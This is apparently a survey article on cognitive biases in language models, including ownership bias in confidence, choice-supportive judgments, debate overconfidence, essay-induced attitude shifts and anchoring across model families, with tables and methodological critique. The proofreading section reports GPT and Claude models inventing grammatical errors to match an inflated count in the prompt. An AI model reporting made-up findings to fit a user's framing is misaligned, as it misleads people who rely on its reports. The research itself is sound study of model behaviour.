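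They could often still read the unstated link in the reasoning (Spain, in the example) from a model's internal activity as it repeated its peers' wrong answer. In Llama, this link was barely detectable when the model could see its own answer, and much clearer when that answer was hidden. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore be changes only in what the model says.

An earlier answer can also influence a model's reply to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked something related, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions differed by one token, so any difference in the second reply had to come from the planted answer. In all 22 open models tested, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, removing a single pattern of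 internal activity left at most 17% of this influence.

The models didn't all use that pattern in the same way. In one version of Qwen3-4B, strengthening the "Yes" pattern pushed the second answer towards "No" on 96% of questions. That model's internal circuit responded to its earlier answer in the opposite way when only the system prompt was changed, from telling it to answer as a survey respondent to telling it to answer as a helpful assistant. Researchers who test a model with a single system prompt could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a trait of the model.

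## Whether a model trusts an answer more because it is its own

When Kumaran and colleagues credited Gemma 3 12B's answer to another model, they also added a warning about the other model's accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a more direct test on six open models and GPT-5.2, keeping the answer the same and changing only whose turn of the conversation it appeared in. All seven models were more confident in the answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's.

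### The same answer in two places

The main experiment used MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The open models were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in a smaller and a larger version. For each question, the experimenters presented all four options, one at a time, as the answer. In the own-answer version, the option appeared in the model's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was in it. In the user-answer version, a single user message contained the question, the option and the request for a confidence rating. The model chose none of these answers itself, and three out of four were wrong.

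They measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model whether the answer was correct and read the probability it assigned to the word "true". They asked it to give its confidence as a percentage. They also had it pick one of seven labels, from "very low" to "very high", and converted the labels to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was in the own-answer version.

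| Model | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

All 21 differences are significant at the 1% level. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher in the own-answer version, by 0.077 for the probability of "true", 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for labels.

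The bias has the same direction in all four families, but its size depends heavily on the measure. Qwen3 30B has the smallest bias of the seven models when measured by the probability of "true" and the largest by the other two measures. Larger models aren't reliably less biased. The larger Llama is less biased than the smaller one by every measure, but the larger Qwen is more biased than the smaller one by two of the three.

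Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test with the open models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and on MMLU questions without the answer options. Confidence was higher in the own-answer version in all 54 comparisons, though five differences were not significant. The average difference ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the questions and the measure. Individual models varied much more. Qwen3 30B's bias in percentages was 35.4 points on MMLU and only 0.7 on the mathematics problems, perhaps because it was nearly certain of those answers in both versions.

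This is the most consistent result across families so far, but the two versions differ in more than whose answer it is. The own-answer version is a conversation of several turns instead of a single message, and in its prompts for percentages and labels, the user asks about "your answer" instead of "the answer". A third version, with the option in the model's turn and a question about "the answer", would show how much of the effect comes from the word "your".

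A model also has some reason to trust its own answers more. The open models answered between 58% and 83% of the MMLU questions correctly on their own, so a genuine record that a model had picked B would be decent evidence for B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models treat an answer in their own turn as one they must have had reason to give. On MMLU the record was false, and the planted answers were right only 25% of the time, so some of the overconfidence there came from trusting answers the models had never given. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper describes the answers on the other question sets as self-generated, and the models were still more confident and worse calibrated when those answers appeared in their own turn.

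The paper contrasts this bias with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should prefer the user's answer. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the user never claims to believe the line reading "Answer: B" in a quiz question. A model could easily show ownership bias in this test and still give up a right answer when the user disagrees.

### Asking as if the user had answered

The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask for the confidence rating there. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. On MMLU, it lowered the average ECE of the six open models by every measure.

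| Measure of confidence | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Label | 0.501 | 0.240 |

These gains come partly from the design, because when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. On the other question sets, the average improvement was between 0.06 and 0.18. Even with the remedy, the percentages on MMLU were off by 43 points on average. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right, but the total was 198% to 315% in the own-answer version and 135% to 243% in the user-answer version, depending on the measure.

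The remedy also changes the level of confidence without clearly making it more informative. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence score would do little to help someone decide which answers to check. The remedy would also presumably worsen the calibration of a model that was already underconfident in its own answers. The test included no Claude or Gemini model.

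### Defending a choice

Choice-supportive bias can also affect how a model judges the options it rejected. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, looked for this bias in GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. All the models they tested are now well out of date.

The first task, which 17 models completed, copied a memory experiment with people. The model chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option came with ten good or bad features, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". The model then had to assign each feature to the right option, with some new features mixed in. The list was still in the conversation, so a model could get every item right by reading carefully. Yet most models were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than about the good features of options they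 had rejected.

Model families differed in where they placed the bad features. GPT models tended to attribute these to the chosen option too, which looks more like assigning every feature to that option than like favouritism. The other families either resembled people or were more biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant bias on this task. Within a family and generation, larger models were usually less biased, though they may simply have been better at finding the features in the text.

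The second task did not require the model to remember anything. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, which the experimenters assigned at random. An evaluating model then learned which candidate had been chosen and commented on the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored the comments from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). Zhuang and colleagues ran this 50 times with each of 19 models. On average, every model commented negatively on the rejected candidate's neutral traits, and most were positive or close to neutral about the chosen candidate's. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest bias. The effect also appeared in four other settings, including public policy and healthcare.

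For comparison, 284 people with a university education made the same kind of choice and wrote their own comments. GPT-4o gave their comments an average score of 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a gap of 4.28 points. Many of the models had a smaller gap. The gap was in the same direction for all 19 models, but its size varied widely.

However, the gap may not come from the act of choosing. A model that prefers one candidate's traits will choose that candidate and also judge its neutral traits more favorably. Random assignment makes the candidates equal on average but not in any single run. A stricter experiment would pick the "chosen" candidate at random and tell the evaluating model that the choice was its own.

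One variation comes close to testing whether ownership affects trust. Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the evaluating model's prompt and kept everything else the same.

| Wording | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |

Adding two words to the prompt increased the gap by about half. The paper tests the gap within each wording but reports no test of the difference between the wordings. It labels the spread of the scores as standard errors, and if that were right, the 1.9-point change could easily be due to chance. But the printed test results roughly fit only if those figures are standard deviations over about 50 runs. In that case, the change is about five standard errors from zero, so the wording probably did affect the gap. Still, two-thirds of the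 larger gap was already there when the prompt didn't mention who had chosen.

### Ten models in debate

A model in a debate writes several long passages of its own and has a reason to defend them. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate in pairs on six policy questions, such as whether G20 countries should share a carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model placed a private bet, from 0 to 100, on its chance of winning.

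The main experiment paired different models. In another, each model debated a copy of itself, and the experimenters told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The table shows the average bet after the opening and closing speeches.

| Model | Different opponent | Change | Told 50% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 → 83.3 | +11.7 | 54.6 → 61.3 | +6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 → 82.7 | +15.4 | 50.1 → 54.3 | +4.3 |
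| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 → 82.1 | +7.1 | 57.1 → 65.8 | +8.8 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 → 84.5 | +7.0 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 → 64.0 | −1.4 | 36.3 → 53.9 | +17.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 → 88.3 | +20.8 | 53.3 → 60.8 | +7.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 → 88.8 | +15.4 | 43.3 → 61.7 | +18.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 → 92.8 | +14.1 | 50.4 → 50.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6 → 80.0 | +5.4 | 49.2 → 55.0 | +5.8 |
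| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.1 → 86.4 | +7.3 | 55.8 → 57.6 | +1.8 |
| All ten | 72.9 → 83.3 | +10.3 | 50.0 → 57.1 | +7.1 |

Against a different opponent, confidence rose significantly in nine of the ten models. The two models at the extremes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, both come from Google. Both Claude models became more confident, but in Harshavardhan's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident when asked to elaborate on its answers. The versions differ, but Claude models seem unlikely to have a fixed tendency to lose confidence as a conversation goes on.

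The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% varied between models. Only six of the ten rose significantly, and o3-mini and QwQ-32B ended where they began. Half of the average rise comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which started well below 50%, so part of their rise was a correction. The other eight models went from 52.6% to 56.9% on average. This smaller rise is still a mistake, though a modest one, because the models had just learned their exact chance of winning.

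### New arguments or ownership?

Confidence might rise in a debate because the model keeps seeing new arguments for its side, whoever wrote them. The format encourages this because both sides wrote each speech at the same time, so each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's when it bet. It had seen one speech of its own and none of its opponent's at the first bet, two and one at the second, and three and two at the third.

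Confidence rose as the debate went on. If it simply followed the share of speeches on each side, it would have been highest after the opening speech, when the model had seen only its own case. The arguments could still have caused the rise, because in the rebuttal and closing speech the model attacks what its opponent has already claimed, then bets before seeing any reply. A neutral reader who stopped at the same point might also think that side was ahead.

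The debates between copies show that the rise in confidence was unjustified. When the opponent is known to be identical, its unseen speech should be expected to be just as good. But these debates don't show whether confidence rose because the model had written the speech or because it reasoned badly from seeing only one side.

Changes to the prompt are more informative. When copies debated without the reminder about 50%, average confidence rose by 11.1 points. When Prasad and Nguyen asked each model to think about why its opponent might win, confidence rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The models were still writing and reading their own speeches, so neither ownership nor repeatedly reading favourable arguments is enough to produce the full rise. The full rise seems to depend on the model attending mostly to its own side. Telling models that their opponent was highly skilled, when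 it was really another copy, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of ownership by giving the same unfinished transcript to a fresh copy of the model, as an observer, and asking it for one side's chance of winning. If the observer's estimate rose as much as the debater's, the arguments would explain the rise. Any extra rise in the debater's estimate would come from having a side or from having written its speeches. A further experiment could separate these two causes by assigning a model a side and giving it speeches it had not written.

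### Essays about Putin

People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they argued for, particularly if they feel they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern in two pre-registered studies.

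In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, such as his overall leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers described the ratings as an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The ratings still moved strongly towards the essay's position, whether it was for or against Putin.

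The second study, with 900 runs, varied how the researchers asked for the essay. In half the runs, they ordered GPT-4o to write it. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that an essay on one side would be more useful to them. They expected this to make no difference to a machine. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations, and higher numbers are more favourable to Putin.

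| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Compared with the control essays, the pro-Putin essay raised the rating by 0.95 when the researchers ordered it and by 1.24 when they offered a choice. The anti-Putin essay lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09, respectively. Offering a choice made the shift significantly larger, but the shift without a choice was still about three-quarters as large. People's attitudes usually change little without a choice.

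Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may occur because the essay is in the conversation, since a model's later text tends to follow the tone of earlier text. They attribute the extra shift when GPT-4o was offered a choice to something resembling a human sense of self. To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays in that condition, they had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and slant. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result.

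In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues (2025) object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can strongly affect a model, so a difference between two phrasings is not evidence of a self. They also report that an essay's slant changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written the essay. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as a person and present new data that they say refute the evidence about authorship.

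The critics are right that the original experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. GPT-4o wrote the essay whether or not the researchers offered a choice, so ownership was the same in both conditions and only the request differed. The larger shift shows that how someone asks for a text can affect how much the text later influences the model, but not that GPT-4o would have been less influenced by the same essay from somebody else.

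Repeated runs of one model inflate *d*, so the effect sizes of up to 4.2 between the two kinds of essay don't mean that GPT-4o is far more suggestible than people. Both studies used only GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the effect of choice extends to other families. The nearest evidence is from Zhuang and colleagues, who found a larger gap when they added "by you". That effect also came from a small change in wording, not from anything the model had done.

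### What stated confidence tracks

Most of these experiments assume that a model's stated confidence is its estimate of being right. Kumaran (2026) questions this assumption in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Kumaran is also the first author of the earlier experiment that showed or hid a model's answer.

In the first stage of the new experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. In the second stage, it is shown its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or withholds it and replies "I don't know". The model hasn't been told about this choice when it gives its rating. The experiment then compares how well the rating predicts whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

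The comparison uses a measure called AUROC. For correctness, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless rating and 1 for a perfect one. For the decision, it compares committed answers with withheld ones in the same way. The quantity of interest is the gap:

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

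GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B each answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, which gives eight combinations of model and question set.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, as a label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

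Stated confidence predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but it was better at predicting whether the model would stand by it. Token confidence identified right answers better than stated confidence did, and in most cases it predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it about equally well.

Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on) showed the same gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Token confidence no longer had an advantage in these models, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. The gap therefore runs in the same direction in models from several developers, though no Claude model was tested.

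Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than its correctness even if it were only an estimate of the chance of being right. If a model commits whenever its confidence is above 70%, for example, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing from stated confidence everything that token confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for the labels, but not correctness (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit, because noise should have predicted neither.

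That last step is doubtful, because a mistaken estimate also affects any decision based on it. A model might have the same 60% chance of being right on two questions but estimate 90% for one and 40% for the other. If it reports those figures and later commits only to the first answer, the errors in its confidence predict what it does but are unrelated to which answer is right, as in the results. A poor estimate, reported faithfully, could therefore look the same as a separate readiness to commit.

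Evidence from inside the models shows that the tendency to commit forms early, but it doesn't settle this either. A simple classifier using Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later commit to that answer. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also took an internal pattern linked to low stated confidence, removed what it shared with token confidence, and strengthened the rest. The model then withheld more answers. A mistaken estimate of the chance of being right could produce both results.

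Under either interpretation, a change in stated confidence is weak evidence that a model has reassessed the facts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fall in confidence on Harshavardhan's open-ended questions may be better understood as less willingness to stand by an interpretation. Ownership bias could likewise mean that a model is more willing to stand by whatever appears in its own turn. The experiment that showed or hid Gemma's answer has the same problem, even though it used token confidence. Gemma was choosing again between the same two options, so its token confidence in its first answer was also its probability of repeating that answer.

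Differences in willingness to answer could especially distort comparisons of confidence between families. On one set of questions, the four models without reasoning had similar accuracy, from 54% to 65%, but they withheld between 9% and 72% of their answers. If stated confidence partly reflects willingness to answer, it could differ between two models mainly because their developers trained them to be more or less cautious. An experiment on self-anchoring could check for this by asking the model, in a copy of each transcript, whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. If seeing its own answer raised a model's stated confidence and willingness to commit but didn't change its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the model would have come to favor the answer more without having learned anything about it.

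## Anchoring on numbers supplied from outside

Researchers have documented anchoring on outside numbers better than any other bias covered so far, so it is a good candidate for a bias that every model family shares. It is easier to study than self-anchoring because the experimenter chooses the anchor and knows which way it should shift the answer. Most models shift their answers towards the anchor, but the size of the shift depends so much on the task that no family is consistently resistant or suggestible.

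### Measuring the pull

The experimenter asks the same question with a low number, a high number and no number, and compares the answers. The usual measure is the anchoring index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{estimate after high anchor}-\text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

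Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In one of them, a wheel showed 10 or 65, and the model had to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that are South American. Its estimate was 23.4% after the low number and 52.1% after the high one, which gives an index of 28.7/55, or 0.52. (The right answer is about 6%.)

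Valencia-Clavijo calculated these estimates by averaging all answers from 0% to 100%, each weighted by the probability the model assigned to it. This method detects shifts too small to change a written answer, but it requires access to the model's output scores.

How the number enters the prompt also affects whether an answer that moves towards it is mistaken. In the standard method, which *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) adapts for models, a prompt might ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and also how many it has. A reader could reasonably infer that the answer is near 2,500. A number from a slot machine gives no information about the answer, so any movement towards it is clearly a mistake.

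### Confident models resist, even when they are wrong

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) used the slot-machine method to find out when models are most easily anchored. They took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments. For one question, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on either 64 or 79, then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The model chose among nine ages from 64 to 79.

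They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the anchor moves from some answers to others:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\bigl|P(y_i\mid\text{no anchor})-P(y_i\mid\text{anchor})\bigr|$$

If the anchor moves 10 percentage points of probability from the answer 70 to the answer 79, the distance is 0.10. A move from 79 to 70 would give the same distance, so Owusu and Feldman checked the direction separately.

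Across six Llama and Qwen models, the distance fell by 0.037 for each standard deviation of extra confidence (*p* = .001). Confidence here means the probability a model gave its most likely answer without an anchor. After controlling for confidence, accuracy made no significant difference (*p* = .48). A model confident in a wrong age resisted the slot machine's number about as well as one confident in the right age. The main results held on a larger set of 99 questions.

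Some of this protection may come from the way models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and an anchor lowers the score of one by 1 relative to the other. If the model's confidence in that answer started at 50%, it would drop to 27%, but if it started at 95%, it would drop only to 87%. Confidence could therefore predict resistance even if the anchor shifted the scores equally on every question.

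The next table gives the results for each model. The distilled models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Change in distance per standard deviation of confidence | Extra distance with a high anchor | Moved towards low anchor | Moved towards high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.055 | 0.056 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 | 64% | 78% |
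| Llama 8B, distilled | −0.066 | 0.023 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −0.023 | 0.046 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | −0.017 | 0.025 | 74% | 90% |

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. When they pooled the models, the link was negligible in base models (−0.012) and significantly stronger in instruction-tuned and distilled ones, by 0.072 and 0.054. They suggest that the pooled link was weak in base models partly because the two models' confidence scales didn't match. In the separate results, instruction tuning left the link unchanged in Llama but made it more than three times as strong in Qwen. The distilled Qwen had the weakest link of all, but it comes from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so it isn't cleanly comparable with the base model in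 the table.

High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. This may be because some high anchors were closer to the true answer, which the analysis doesn't adjust for. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 was off by one year and the low anchor of 64 by 14. Both anchors were also among the nine possible answers in that example, and a model may favour a number merely because it appears in the prompt.

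Instruction tuning made the direction of the shift less reliable. A low anchor changed the answers of the tuned Qwen and Llama models but did not clearly lower them. Qwen moved towards the anchor on exactly half the questions, as it would by chance, and Llama did so on 32 of 50. The paper marks the Llama result as significant at the 1% level, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

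### Fresh questions and known answers

The wheel-of-fortune experiment is famous, so a model may repeat the published result from its training data. Valencia-Clavijo therefore kept the original question only as a check and wrote five new questions, replacing African countries with other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Each question appeared once with the original anchors and once with a new pair the same distance apart. The averages below come from the published results for the ten new versions.

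| Model | Average shift (points) | Average index | Range of shifts | Shift on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.3 | 0.44 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 | 0.41 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 62.8 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 0.39 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.19 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 7.4 | 0.13 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 9.5 |

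The shift was positive in 58 of 60 cases, and both exceptions were in Llama 2. Memorisation can't explain most of these shifts, because the effect appeared on the new questions, and two models shifted less on the famous question than on the others. Only Llama 2's result on the famous question looks suspicious.

Three models had an average index close to the human 0.36, and three were far below it. The models are all long out of date, and they differ in size and age as well as developer, so the gaps can't be attributed to family. Valencia-Clavijo also ranks the models by a sensitivity score, but this combines the shift with a measure of how much the anchor text contributes to the model's output scores. Phi-2 ranks second on it despite having the smallest average shift.

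Memory can also hide anchoring, because a model that has memorized the answer can give it without using the anchor. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented goods. The median anchoring index was exactly zero on the first set and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the second. People typically score about 0.49. Bose points out that the second result may not be a bias, since the anchor was the only information the model had about something that doesn't exist. Neither set tested the situation people are often in, where they know a little about a question and rely partly on the anchor.

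Recent models also show little anchoring on factual questions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) pre-registered a test with 50 questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the right answer and two-thirds of it, and the prompt attributed them either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang used logarithms to calculate the index so that questions with very large and very small answers would count equally. When the prompt described the anchor as random, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120B. It was 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which means that model nearly copied the anchor.

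Jhang planned formal anchoring tests of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash but dropped them after a preliminary round because the models could already answer too many of the questions. A low anchoring index on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that an anchor wouldn't affect a model on a question it couldn't answer.

### Haggling over a price

Practical tasks often require judgments that a model can't make by remembering an answer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over goods from real online listings. The seller either received no special instruction or had to open above its target price. Each model ran 322 negotiations per condition, with new personality descriptions each time.

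The researchers converted the final price into the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price, 0 if it pays a maximum that the researchers set for scoring, and negative above that. In one example with GPT-4o on both sides, the buyer's target for an apartment was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, which put the maximum at $2,244. When the seller opened at $2,750 instead of $2,550, the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450 and the buyer's utility fell from 0.13 to −0.29.

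| Buyer | Seller | Average fall in buyer's utility | Average fall if the buyer was warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

A high opening offer left the buyer worse off in every pairing. The buyer's result fell most with Llama 3, but the seller was also Llama 3, which was by far the softest seller without the instruction to open high. The instruction therefore had the most room to change the seller's behavior, so the larger fall doesn't show that Llama 3 is the most easily anchored buyer. Some movement toward an opening offer is also reasonable because, unlike a slot machine's number, the offer gives real information about what the seller will accept.

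Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before replying, are less prone to anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost significantly less than Qwen2.5. OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o unless the prompt warned it about the seller's tactic. Outside negotiation, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning made no difference to anchoring in seven models. Anchoring was the only bias tested that went in the same direction as in humans.

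### Grading work that already has a score

Companies use language models to grade text, and a grader's prompt sometimes includes the score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score affects the next one. Eight models graded 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, although the text never changed and the researchers had picked the score at random from below 4.

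| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
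| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave significantly lower scores. Among the three Llama models, the change ranged from almost none to a drop of 0.25, and the differences didn't follow model size.

It isn't clear that this is anchoring, because the study used only low earlier scores, and a general tendency to mark down revised work could produce the same results. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 almost always gave 5 when the prompt didn't mention a revision. When the prompt included an earlier score, the probability of a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%. It hardly mattered whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, although an anchor of 1.0 ought to have a stronger effect. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's grade did follow the number, rising by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Testing earlier scores of 4.5 or 5 would help to settle the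 question.

Two simple remedies failed on that summary. Requiring step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63, and telling the model to disregard the earlier score still produced a drop of 0.46. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is the only safe fix, and doing so has no downside when the grader doesn't need that score.

### Finding as many errors as the prompt mentions

Families differ most sharply on a proofreading task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. One prompt stated an error count two higher than the true one, and another stated a count two lower. A model that fully followed the stated count would report four more errors with the first prompt than with the second.

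| Model | Difference in reported errors | Share of the four-error gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.28 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 4% |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated number from the prompt exactly in at least 93% of their replies, and the Gemini models never did. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported six, five of which it had made up, such as spaces before punctuation.

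Yang warns that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions. A prompt that states as fact that there are exactly six errors, and asks for all of them, is close to an instruction to report six. The GPT and Claude models may have been following that instruction rather than anchoring, and the result is arguably closer to sycophancy.

The Gemini models may not be more resistant either. They undercounted the errors by two to three in every condition, and in a follow-up they often left out the corrected text they were asked for. Every model had the same limit on reply length, which could have affected Gemini more than the others. For these reasons, Yang treats the differences between families as descriptive.

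### Direction, size and conditions

The direction of the anchoring effect generalises best, since estimates usually move towards the anchor in every family with enough data. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), eight models looked for security flaws in code after reading a prompt designed to anchor them. Six responded in the expected direction. GPT went the opposite way, and Mistral followed mildly worded anchors but moved against strong ones. Part of GPT's reversal is doubtful, because one of its two anchoring effects wasn't significant in two of the three programming languages. Estimates also moved away from the anchor in some versions of Vaccaro's experiment.

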